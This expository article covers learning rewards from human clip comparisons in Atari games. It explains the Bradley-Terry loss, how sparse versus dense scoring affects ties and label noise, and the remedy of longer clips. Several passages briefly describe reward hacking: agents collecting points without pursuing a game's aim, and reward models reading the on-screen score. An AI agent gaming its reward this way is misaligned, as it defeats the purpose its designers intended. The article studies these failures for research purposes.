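# Learning rewards in Atari games: how sparse and dense scores change what human feedback can teach

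## Atari games, game scores and rewards learned from people

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is free software that runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, as tasks for learning programs. The program sees the screen, chooses joystick movements and receives the points that the game awards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues hid the points and had people judge short recordings of play, so the program had to infer its goal from those judgements. They then used the hidden score to measure how well it had done. Other researchers have since repeated and varied this test, and its outcome depends heavily on how often a game awards points. Some games award them every few seconds, while in others a player can go minutes without earning any.

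### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the learning program, or agent, receives an observation (here, what is on the screen), takes an action (a joystick movement) and gets back a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected value of

$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

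where $R_1$ is the next reward, $R_2$ the one after it, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Christiano and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99. Their agent made about 15 decisions a second, so a point seven seconds away counted for roughly a third of an immediate one, and a point a minute away for about one ten-thousandth. Researchers still judge the finished agent by its plain total of points. As Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, observe, agents tend to reach higher totals when they train on the discounted sum.

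### What the ALE provides

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built the Arcade Learning Environment to test general competence, meaning how well one agent design handles many tasks that nobody had tuned it for. Most researchers cite the article by its 2013 journal publication date. The team wanted tasks that were varied, interesting enough to represent real-world problems, and made by an independent party, so that no experimenter could tailor them to an algorithm. Commercial games for human players met all of these conditions.

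The console's hardware is simple, with a 160-by-210-pixel screen, a joystick and button that allow 18 different actions, and 128 bytes of working memory. The ALE runs the original game code on Stella, an open-source emulator of the console, at up to 6,000 frames a second, compared with 60 on the real machine. It also adds a small layer for each game that finds the score and detects the end of play. In most games, the reward at each step is the change in score since the previous frame. Below, "true score" means the game's points.

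A handful of conventions have grown up around the software, and nearly every experiment with it relies on them.

With frame skipping, the agent chooses an action every few frames and the ALE repeats that action in between. The usual number is now four frames, which gives about 15 agent steps a second. Researchers also shrink the picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and give the agent the last four pictures together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the use of several pictures with the example of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A single picture shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

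Sticky actions add randomness, which the Atari console lacked. Without them, the same joystick movements from the same start always produce the same game, so an agent can score by memorising a sequence. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that records everything it has tried and replays the best sequence with an occasional random change. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, compared with 673 for DQN, the deep Q-network that first made neural networks successful on these games. The researchers then added sticky actions, making the ALE ignore the agent's new action a quarter of the time and repeat the previous one. The Brute's average fell to 148 points, while DQN's barely changed, at 687.

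The early reward-learning experiments did not have the safeguard of sticky actions. Christiano and colleagues, and later Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, began each game with a random number of idle steps, which varies the start but leaves everything after it deterministic. Their scores are therefore not strictly comparable with results under today's defaults. The Farama Foundation's current documentation, *Environments*, warns that sticky actions can lower an agent's performance.

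Reward clipping goes back to Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, who in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. One game may award a single point where another awards hundreds, and clipping let them use the same learning rate for all games. However, it also prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. Experiments such as those in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clip rewards during training but report the raw game score.

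To compare across games, researchers convert raw scores to human-normalised ones:

$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random player's score}}$$

A score of 0 then means the agent did no better than random button-pressing, and 1 means it matched the human. The result depends heavily on who the human was. In Seaquest, a submarine shooting game, Bellemare and colleagues recorded 108 points for random play, 156 for a beginner who had never touched an Atari game, and 665 for their best learning agent, which gives the agent a score of 11.6, or 1,160% of human performance. The expert game tester whose recordings Ibarz and colleagues used averaged 74,374 points, and measured against that player the same agent scores less than 1%. The expert's games ran for about nine minutes and the agent's stopped at five, but adjusting for time would not close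 a gap that large.

The ALE is now maintained by the Farama Foundation, a non-profit for open-source reinforcement learning software. According to the foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026), version 0.12.0 came out on 29 May 2026 and let the games run in a web browser. The latest release of the foundation's Python package, *ale-py*, is 0.12.1, which reads the score and detects when the game ends for more than 100 titles.

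### Why anyone would learn a reward

Atari games have scoring rules written by their designers, but most tasks that people might want a machine to do have no such rules. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A reward for scrambling an egg would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A formula that only roughly captures what makes a good scrambled egg can lead to reward hacking, where the robot finds behaviour that increases the reward without producing a good scrambled egg.

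People could instead show the agent what to do, but nobody can demonstrate the movement if the agent's body is too unlike a human one, and an agent that only imitates will not do much better than the person it copies. A person could also supply the reward directly by rating every step, but this would take too long. A standard Atari training run lasts 50 million agent steps, or 200 million frames, which Machado and colleagues put at about 38 days of continuous play.

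When the reward is learned, a person has to judge only a small sample of the agent's behaviour. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict those judgements and then rates the rest. In the largest schedule that Ibarz and colleagues ran, the annotator compared 6,800 pairs of clips, which takes about nine hours at their estimate of 750 labels an hour. Those clips cover at most 340,000 agent steps, well under 1% of the agent's experience.

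A clip is a stretch of 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds of play. The annotator watches two clips and chooses the better one, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell", and the researchers discard any pair that gets the last answer. Christiano and colleagues told their annotators to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got there, so having more lives left or having reached a later level did not count in a clip's favor. Each remaining answer becomes a preference label, a pair of numbers $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$: (1, 0) if the first clip is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

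Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because they found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent marks out of ten, even though a mark would carry more information.

The process is a loop. The agent plays and improves its policy using the reward model's current output. The researchers cut pairs of clips from its recent play, the annotator labels them, and the reward model trains on the new labels together with older ones. The annotator has to keep labeling clips because the agent keeps reaching new situations.

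### From comparisons to numbers

The annotator never states a reward, and the agent needs one at every step. The bridge between them is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $\hat r(o)$ for the reward model's output on observation $o$, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the sums of its outputs over the first and second clip. The formula gives the probability that the annotator prefers clip 1:

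$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the sums matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Training adjusts the network so that these predictions match the labels. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, added up over all labelled pairs:

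$$\text{loss} = -\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) - \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)$$

Suppose the agent is playing Breakout. In clip 1 the ball breaks two bricks, and a half-trained reward model outputs 0.6 at each of those moments and 0 at the other 23 steps, so the outputs add up to $S_1 = 1.2$. In clip 2 the ball drifts across the screen, and the outputs add up to $S_2 = 0.2$. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73.

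| Annotator's label | Loss | Effect of training on $S_1 - S_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 better | 0.31 | a mild push upwards (slope 0.27) |
| Clip 2 better | 1.31 | a strong push downwards (slope 0.73) |
| Tie | 0.81 | a mild push downwards, towards 0 (slope 0.23) |

The more surprising a person's answer is to the reward model, the more it changes the model. A tie moves the two clips' summed predicted rewards closer together, and even a perfect prediction of a tie leaves a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69.

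The label applies to the whole clip, so it does not show that the person preferred the clip because of the two broken bricks and not the colour of the paddle. The network can learn this only from many pairs in which broken bricks keep appearing in the preferred clip and other details do not.

The formula also does not fix a zero point for the outputs. Because both clips have the same length, adding 5 to every output leaves every prediction unchanged. Multiplying every output by a positive constant changes the predictions but not the ranking of policies. Researchers can therefore rescale the outputs before passing them to the agent. Ibarz and colleagues set the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 0.05 because the learning algorithm is sensitive to the size of its rewards.

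Annotators also sometimes press the wrong key. The unmodified formula gives such a mistake almost zero probability when the two clips' reward sums are far apart, so a single mistake can badly distort the network. Both teams therefore assumed that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time, which replaces $\hat P$ with $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. If the sums differ by 10 and the annotator accidentally picks the worse clip, the loss is about 3 instead of about 10.

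Language-model developers use the same formula and loss to train on human preferences between answers. In that setting, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the formula assumes that a single number can express how good each option is, and that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. People can violate both assumptions. An Atari score always satisfies them, so experiments whose labels come from the score cannot show how well the method works when the assumptions fail.

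### Why Atari

When an agent learns a task like scrambling eggs from human judgements, the only way to check the result is to ask more humans. Atari games have a true score, which researchers can hide from the agent throughout training and then use to measure its performance without relying on anyone's opinion. Ibarz and colleagues chose the games for this reason, and also because they were among the most diverse tasks then available and were hard enough to need neural networks. Earlier work on learning from preferences had mostly dealt with small problems in which the researchers could describe the situation by a few hand-picked features and assume that the reward was a weighted sum of them. No such list of features exists for the pixels of a racing game, and certainly none that also fits a maze of ladders and keys.

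The true score can also replace human judgments during an experiment. Christiano and colleagues wrote a synthetic oracle, a program that takes the annotator's place and picks the clip with the higher true score. It reports a tie when the scores are equal, which happens often in games where most clips contain no points. The oracle labels clips instantly, without fatigue and at no cost, so a team can repeat a run several times or try four different amounts of feedback on nine games. Most published Atari results on comparisons come from oracles, with human annotators used as a check on a smaller number of runs. Researchers also use this method outside Atari. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, trains agents on reward models fitted to 5,000 pairs of segments that a program labelled from the true reward.

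The oracle also helps diagnose why an agent trained on a learned reward plays badly. The reward model may be wrong, or the reward may be fine and the agent too weak to exploit it. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three versions of the same agent: one on the true score, one on a reward model with oracle labels, and one on a reward model with human labels. A gap between the first two comes from learning from comparisons instead of the true score, while a gap between the last two comes from the people's mistakes, their uneven working hours, or an idea of good play that differs from what the game scores.

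That last possibility points to a weakness in using the score as the answer key, since a score only measures what the game's designer chose to count. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can score highly by collecting small rewards over and over while ignoring what a human player would take to be the aim. A high score can also mislead because agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward from the game or from people, score well in some Atari games.

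### Hiding the score

Atari games show the score on the screen, so an agent can see it even when the reward is withheld. Christiano and colleagues therefore blacked out the score area in all seven of their games. In BeamRider, a space shooter, they also covered the count of enemy ships, which falls as the agent shoots them down. In the racing game Enduro, they covered the speedometer. Enduro awards points continuously in proportion to the car's speed, as Ibarz and colleagues note, so the speedometer comes close to displaying the reward.

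Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward models directly on the true rewards of Breakout and Seaquest, leaving the score visible on screen. They then blurred one patch of the screen at a time and found that the model's output depended most on the ball in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest. Seaquest updates its display at the moment it awards the points, while Breakout does so one step later. The Seaquest network could therefore detect rewards from changed pixels in the score area, without recognising submarines or even digits.

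It is harder to say how much this shortcut harms the agent. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display, the Seaquest reward model's output became much noisier, and an agent trained on it earned 540 points, compared with 712 with the display. But the score of an agent trained on the true reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934, so removing the display seems to have hurt play for some other reason too. There is reason to black out the score regardless of these figures, because a reward model that relies on the display has learned nothing about the game, and tasks outside games have no such display. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing it from every Atari test of reward learning.

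The score has to be blacked out identically in the expert's recordings and in the agent's own view. Ibarz and colleagues found by accident that when the two masks differed slightly, the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depended most on the recordings.

A subtler leak is the signal that a life or a game has ended. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that an agent can score highly in Breakout on a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive and 0 for dying, because it has to keep returning the ball to survive, and longer games score higher. With negative rewards the effect reverses, and the agent tries to end the game as fast as it can. This is a particular danger for a reward model trained on comparisons, because its zero point is arbitrary. The agent is rewarded for staying alive if the model's outputs are slightly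 above zero and for dying early if they are slightly below, though no annotator has asked for either.

Christiano and colleagues prevented this leak by not telling the agent when it lost a life or when the game ended. When the game restarts, the agent sees the opening screen again as part of one continuous episode. A constant added to every reward then adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, so it no longer favours any policy.

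The remedy creates another problem, because dying does not reduce the score in most of these games. An oracle that compares points would rate a clip in which the agent dies the same as one in which it does nothing. A human annotator would readily prefer the second clip, and the written instructions described getting shot as "very bad". Christiano and colleagues therefore had the oracle subtract a penalty from any clip in which the game ended. The agent never receives this penalty directly, so the reward model has to learn it from the labels, just as it learns the value of breaking a brick.

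They made an exception for Pong, probably because of its rules. The agent already loses a point for each missed ball, and a match ends when either side reaches 21, so a penalty for the match ending would punish winning as well as losing.

In the other games the size of the penalty matters. Seaquest's submarine has to surface for air or the player loses a life. Ibarz and colleagues, who adopted the same procedure, found that their agent never learned to surface, because the time it saved by staying down to shoot was worth more than the small penalty.

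## What counts as a sparse or a dense score

A game has a dense score if it changes often during ordinary play, and a sparse score if it changes so rarely that long stretches of play earn nothing. Researchers have never agreed on a number that separates the two. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) calls a game dense if an agent can expect a reward every few steps on average, and sparse if it often needs a long sequence of correct actions to get one. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) calls rewards sparse if an agent that picks every action with equal probability has almost no chance of getting one. Both definitions fit the extreme cases, but they can classify the games in between differently.

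### Breakout and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge

In Breakout, each brick the ball knocks out adds 1 to 7 points, depending on its row (Pivovarov and Shumsky, 2025, *MARTI-5*). A single bounce off the paddle can be enough to score. An agent that moves its paddle at random will sometimes do this, which gives it a success to learn from.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground temple, and the first points come from a key in the opening room. To reach it, as Sasikumar describes, the player has to:

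1. climb down a ladder;
2. jump onto a pole;
3. jump from there onto a raised platform;
4. climb down another ladder;
5. walk left and jump to avoid an enemy;
6. climb one more ladder and take the key.

The score stays at zero until the last of these steps. The player must then go back with the key and open one of two doors to leave the room, as Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. The first level has 23 more rooms. The player loses a life after a bad fall or a touch from the enemy.

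If random joystick movements completed each of the six steps one time in ten, they would complete all six in a row once in a million attempts. The true odds are unknown, but trained agents have done badly too. Bellemare and colleagues report that DQN averaged 0.02 points a game after 200 million frames of training. The key is worth 100 points, so DQN took it in at most one game in 5,000.

More training does not help much. As Catacora Ocana and colleagues explain, if every reward so far has been zero, the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another. It keeps acting at random, which has already failed to find the key.

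### Four properties behind one word

People may use "sparse" to refer to how often points come, how long after the deciding action they come, how likely random play is to reach them, or how much they vary in size. Montezuma's Revenge is sparse in almost all of these senses, which makes the differences between them easy to overlook.

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) offers a formal definition of how often points come. Picture a game as a network in which every possible situation is a dot and every possible move from one situation to the next is an arrow. Let $E$ be the set of all arrows, and $E^+$ the set of arrows that earn more than the usual reward, which is typically zero. The reward density is

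$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{|E^+|}{|E|}$$

and a task has sparse rewards if $\mathcal{D}$ is above zero but far below 1. The definition sets no threshold, though it does allow researchers to rank tasks. The paper also argues that sparsity alone is an unreliable guide to how hard a task is.

Even a score that changes often can change long after the action that caused it. In Pong, a table-tennis game, a winning return doesn't change the score until the ball has crossed the screen and passed the opponent. By then the agent has taken many other actions, and it has to work out which of them mattered. Discounting makes long delays worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives half a minute after the mistake counts for about 1% of its full value.

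Whether random play scores any points depends partly on the distance to the reward, as with the key in Montezuma's Revenge. Catacora Ocana and colleagues point out that it can also depend on timing, because a nearby reward may be available for only a few steps and a random player is rarely there at the right moment.

The size and sign of rewards also matter. In the jungle game Pitfall!, treasures are worth thousands of points but lie far apart, while rolling logs and falls into holes take points away. An agent that wanders about will lose points long before it finds a treasure, so it can easily learn that standing still is best. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) compared five agents on this game, of which three scored exactly 0 and two scored below 0. Reward clipping removes most differences in size during ordinary training, but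 an oracle that compares clips of play by true score still uses the full point values.

### The 2016 classification

The most widely used sorting of the games comes from an appendix by Bellemare and colleagues, who wanted games for testing exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. They asked how well an agent does with ε-greedy, a simple way of exploring that DQN uses. The agent takes the action it currently rates best, except that a small fraction ε of the time it picks an action at random.

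A game counts as easy exploration if ε-greedy exploration is enough to find a high-scoring policy. The researchers divided the easy games by how the agents ended up playing them. Ostrovski and colleagues explain that "human-optimal" games are those in which agents like DQN play at human level or better. In "score exploit" games, the agent gets a high score without pursuing the game's stated objective, so a low true score may mean only that a human annotator disliked that way of playing. The remaining games count as hard exploration, and only these are labeled as having dense or sparse rewards.

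| Exploration | Group | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Human-optimal (28) | Boxing, Breakout, Enduro, Phoenix, Pong, Skiing, Space Invaders and 21 others |
| Easy | Score exploit (8) | Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham, Up 'n Down |
| Hard | Dense reward (10) | Alien, Amidar, Bank Heist, Frostbite, H.E.R.O., Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert, Surround, Wizard of Wor, Zaxxon |
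| Hard | Sparse reward (7) | Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris, Venture |

Bellemare and colleagues call this table a rough taxonomy. Ostrovski and colleagues, who reprinted it, describe "sparse" and "dense" as qualitative descriptors. The table is based on judgement, not on measured scoring rates. It also doesn't show how often players score in the 36 easy games, which readers often assume are the dense ones.

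### Games that fit badly

Skiing is in the easy group. The player steers a skier downhill between pairs of flags, and the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the run. An agent finds this penalty without any skill, because careless skiing incurs it, but has difficulty connecting it with a turn taken many seconds earlier. Bellemare and colleagues list Skiing, Asteroids, Double Dunk and Ice Hockey among the games in which DQN did little or no better than random play. They also place all four in the human-optimal group, although by their own definition the games do not belong there.

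How often an agent scores can depend heavily on its learning algorithm. In Enduro, points come steadily once the car is moving well, but an agent that never gets that far sees none. In the same set of experiments, DQN averaged 348 points in Enduro, while A3C averaged 0.00 after 200 million frames. A3C trains on several copies of the game at once and draws its actions from learned probabilities. It also did little better than random play in five other games from the easy groups: Battle Zone, Bowling, Kangaroo, Robotank and Skiing.

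H.E.R.O. has the opposite combination, with frequent points and hard exploration. The player flies through a mine to rescue trapped miners and earns points along the way for killing creatures and blasting walls. An agent can therefore learn something from its first minutes of play. But those points do not show it the route to the miner, and it cannot reach the later levels without finding that route. Agents can still score well above zero in a game labeled "hard". A3C averaged 32,613 points in H.E.R.O., and DQN averaged 12,141.

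Freeway belongs to the sparse and hard group, yet some agents play it almost perfectly. The player walks a chicken across a busy road and gets one point only on reaching the other side, as *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes. That paper treats both Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge as sparse, but considers Freeway easy to search and Montezuma's Revenge difficult. The evidence that Freeway is easy is mixed. DQN averages about 31 crossings a game, close to the 33 of the best agent in the comparison by Ostrovski and colleagues, while A3C averages none. Luck also affects the results. In *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam and Sastry (2017) trained an agent on Freeway ten times without an exploration bonus, and only six of the runs ever found a reward. In the other four, the chicken drifted back and forth without getting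 across.

Papers disagree about which Atari games have sparse rewards. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) uses Pong to test learning from "sparse, delayed rewards", and Breakout for its smooth changes in score. Pivovarov and Shumsky call both games sparse because rewards come only at the end of an episode, which seems to conflict with their own remark that each brick in Breakout earns points. Panahi and colleagues describe the rewards in Space Invaders as large and sparse, while *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* calls them relatively dense. Achiam and Sastry found that simple exploration succeeds in Pong without any help, so even if Pong's rewards are sparse, they do not make the game hard to explore.

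### Measured rates, and why they depend on the player

Counting would seem to be the way to settle such disputes, but nobody can count every arrow in the network of an Atari game. The console's 128 bytes of memory alone allow up to $2^{1024}$ different states. Researchers therefore record some play and count the steps on which the score changed. For a policy $\pi$, this estimates

$$\rho(\pi) = \frac{\text{expected number of scoring steps when } \pi \text{ plays}}{\text{expected number of steps when } \pi \text{ plays}}$$

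which describes the player as much as the game.

*Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains the clearest evidence of this. It compares recordings of DQN from the start of training, when it played almost at random, with recordings from the end.

| Game | 2016 group | Scoring steps, start of training | Scoring steps, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
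| Krull | Score exploit | 13.2% | 41.7% |
| Boxing | Human-optimal | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| Gopher | Human-optimal | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Seaquest | Score exploit | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Assault | Human-optimal | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Asterix | Human-optimal | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Amidar | Hard, dense | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Demon Attack | Human-optimal | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Frostbite | Hard, dense | 4.2% | 2.9% |

In Seaquest, the share of steps that scored rose fivefold, from one in 67 to one in 13. A better player aims more accurately and wastes less time, so it scores on more of its steps. Frostbite is the exception. The share fell there, and the paper does not explain why. The trained agent did not necessarily earn fewer points in Frostbite, because these percentages don't measure how much each scoring step is worth.

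The share of rewarded steps is low in absolute terms in all nine games. In every game except Krull, even the trained agent's score stayed the same on more than 90% of steps. If "sparse" meant only that this share was low, nearly every Atari game would count as sparse.

Other counts fit the 2016 groups no better. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) reports that an expert agent takes an average of 3 steps per reward in Q*bert, 5 in Space Invaders, 10 in Breakout and 76 in Phoenix, yet Q*bert is grouped with the hard-exploration games and Phoenix with the easy ones. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports lower rates for two of the same games, equivalent to one reward in 28 steps for Space Invaders and one in 23 for Breakout. The two papers used different agents and may have counted steps differently,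 so small gaps between their figures mean little. But the gap for Space Invaders is more than fivefold, which is a reason not to quote a single rate for any game.

The same paper found that the score changed on 1.36% of steps in Pong, or once in 73 steps. At 15 steps a second, that is about every five seconds. The score changes about as often for a beginner playing at random, but nearly always for the worse. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) estimates that a rally lasts about 60 steps and that a random agent wins a point only once in 2,230 steps, or one rally in 37. The random agent's average result of −20.4 in a match to 21, listed by Pivovarov and Shumsky, implies almost the same odds. A beginner therefore waits about two and a half minutes to win a point. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball cut that wait to about 820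 steps.

How often Freeway gives points varies even more with how it is played. Bellemare and colleagues ran a program that alternated between waiting and holding the joystick up, for 250,000 frames at a time. Over two periods of walking, the chicken reached the far side 1,285 times, or about once every six and a half seconds. A player who knows only to keep walking therefore scores fairly regularly, while one who presses buttons at random may never score. An agent that learns from human feedback starts out pressing buttons at random, so its first clips come from the stage of training when points are usually rarest.

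## How much one comparison teaches when points are rare

If neither of two clips contains any points, a synthetic oracle can usually only declare a tie. A rough model shows how often this happens. Suppose that points arrive at random moments, independently of one another, at an average rate of $r$ per second, and that each clip lasts $L$ seconds. One clip is then empty with probability $e^{-rL}$, and both clips of a pair are empty with probability

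$$e^{-rL} \times e^{-rL} = e^{-2rL}$$

A 25-step clip lasts 1.67 seconds, so a pair covers 3.33 seconds of play. The table shows the formula's results for 6,800 labels, the number in Ibarz and colleagues' largest schedule.

| Average time between points | Pairs with no points | Labels that involve points | Pairs with points in both clips | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 19% | about 5,500 | about 2,200 | 1.58 bits |
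| 60 seconds | 95% | about 370 | about 5 | 0.35 bits |
| 300 seconds | 99% | about 75 | probably none | 0.10 bits |

The last column assumes that all points are worth the same. When a point arrives every two seconds, the three possible answers (first clip, second clip, tie) are about equally likely, so each answer carries as much information as a choice among three can. When points are five minutes apart, the answer is nearly always "tie", so it is easy to predict and carries little information. At 750 labels an hour, the three cases yield roughly 1,200, 270 and 70 bits an hour, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that human comparisons yield a few hundred bits an hour.

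Real games break the model's assumptions. Points often come in bursts, which leaves more clips empty than evenly spaced points would at the same average rate. The oracle's penalty for the end of a game also breaks some ties. Most importantly, the scoring rate depends on the player and changes during training. Christiano and colleagues took their first 500 comparisons from an untrained agent. In the 60-second case, about 27 of those would involve points. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an untrained agent almost never reaches the key, probably none would. *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on robot arms, describes the same circular problem, in which useful comparisons need clips that differ in progress, but the agent makes no progress until it has a reward to follow. *SPEAR* uses a vision-language model to write a temporary reward, which the agent follows until it stops improving.

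### What a tie adds

A tie means that the two clips have the same total reward. After many ties between clips of an explorer walking, climbing and standing still, the reward model outputs nearly the same value for all of these scenes. This is useful because an untrained network gives them arbitrary values, and the agent would otherwise train on the differences. But a network that outputs the same value for every picture predicts every tie perfectly, so ties alone cannot show which event earns points.

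The training loss reflects this. For a tie, where each clip gets half a vote, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\hat P-\tfrac12\log(1-\hat P) = -\tfrac12\log\big[\hat P(1-\hat P)\big]$$

The product $\hat P(1-\hat P)$ is largest when $\hat P$ is one half, where it equals one quarter. A perfectly predicted tie also has $\hat P$ at one half, and its loss is still $\log 2$, or 0.693. The loss on a clear preference approaches zero as the predicted probability of that preference approaches one. The lowest possible average loss over all labels is therefore the share of ties times 0.693. Ibarz and colleagues call this minimum the label entropy.

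When points come every 2 seconds, about 34% of pairs are ties, including those where both clips contain the same number of points, so the lowest possible loss is 0.24. When points come every 60 seconds, it is 0.66. A network that outputs a constant has a loss of 0.693 in both cases. Learning the game's reward perfectly would lower the loss by 0.45 in the 2-second case, but by less than 0.04 in the 60-second case.

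Ibarz and colleagues plotted the reward model's loss against its floor for nine games. The floors were high in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge because a large share of the labels were ties. The loss stayed close to the floor in these two games, as it did in BeamRider and Breakout. It was 50% to 100% above the floor in H.E.R.O., Q\*bert and Seaquest, and more than four times the floor in Enduro.

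These gaps don't reliably show how good the learned reward is. In the 60-second case, a network that has learned nothing is only 6% above the floor. In Enduro the gap is large because points accumulate continuously, so two almost identical clips can differ by one point, and the oracle then labels one as better when the network cannot tell them apart. The network still learned that crashes are bad, and the agent drove well.

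Researchers disagree about whether half a vote for each clip is the right way to record a tie. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) objects that the standard formula cannot handle equal preferences, since it gives probabilities only for one clip or the other winning, not for a tie. Forcing annotators to choose by removing the tie button would not help. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a reward model trained on forced choices badly misjudges how strongly people prefer one option to another. If annotators choose at random when they see no difference, the average effect on the network is the same as a tie's, but each random label adds noise. In the 60-second case, more than 6,400 of the 6,800 labels would be random.

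Christiano and colleagues reported that ties were fairly common in games with sparse rewards but never made up a large majority of their data, and that ties remain informative as long as they are not too common. The model above is consistent with this for the games they used. In the model, empty pairs become a majority only when points are more than about 4.8 seconds apart. At Pong's measured rate of one point every 73 steps, about half of the pairs are empty. At the rates measured for DQN in Seaquest, the share is 47% at the start of training and 2% at the end. None of the seven games Christiano and colleagues used belongs to the sparse and hard group of the 2016 classification, so their remark does not extend to Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge.

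### Mistaken labels

Human annotators in the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues gave the wrong label 5% to 10% of the time. Suppose that the rate is 5%, that it is the same for all pairs, and that a mistake on an empty pair always takes the form of a preference for one of the clips. Among 6,800 labels there would then be:

| Average time between points | False preferences on empty pairs | Correct labels on pairs with points |
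|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | about 60 | about 5,240 |
| 60 seconds | about 320 | about 350 |
| 300 seconds | about 340 | about 70 |

When points are 2 seconds apart, about 280 labels on pairs with points are also wrong, but mistakes are still a small minority. When points are 60 seconds apart, a stated preference between two clips is almost as likely to be a slip as a response to points. At five minutes apart, slips outnumber correct labels by nearly five to one.

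The 10% allowance for random answers gives little protection here because it was meant for mistakes on clear cases. When neither clip in a pair contains points, the network gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The allowance doesn't change that prediction, and it reduces the gradient from a false preference only from 0.50 to 0.45.

Random labelling errors do less harm than systematic ones, because they partly cancel out while systematic errors add up. The 350 correct labels all favour clips in which points were scored, while the 320 false ones favour arbitrary scenery. A network with enough labels could learn to tell correct labels from false ones, but with a few hundred it may memorise the errors instead. This fits the finding by Ibarz and colleagues that such errors did clear damage in Montezuma's Revenge but little in most other games.

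Assuming a uniform error rate may also understate how often people choose wrongly in sparse games. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, had people compare clips of simulated robots and checked their answers against the true reward. The closer the two clips were in reward, the more often people chose wrongly. In a game with rare points, nearly every pair of clips is close in reward.

### Longer clips

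The obvious remedy is longer clips. In the 60-second case, clips must last about 21 seconds, or 312 agent steps, for half of all pairs to contain a point ($e^{-2L/60} = 1/2$). With points five minutes apart, they must last 104 seconds.

The oracle could compare such clips as easily as short ones, but people would take longer. Christiano and colleagues found that annotators need a moment to make sense of any clip, and that for longer clips the judging time grows roughly in proportion to length. They used the shortest clips for which this proportionality held. A 21-second clip would therefore take about 12 times as long to judge as a 1.7-second one. In the nine hours that 6,800 short comparisons take, an annotator could compare about 545 pairs of long clips. Some 270 of these would contain points, fewer than the 370 from short clips. When judging time is proportional to length, longer clips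 don't yield more pairs with points, because doubling the length halves the number of labels and at most doubles the share of pairs with points.

Longer clips do reduce the damage from mistakes. At the same 5% error rate, the 545 labels would include about 14 false preferences on empty pairs, compared with 260 correct labels on pairs with points. With short clips, the two numbers were almost equal. This advantage shrinks if people make more mistakes when remembering 42 seconds of play.

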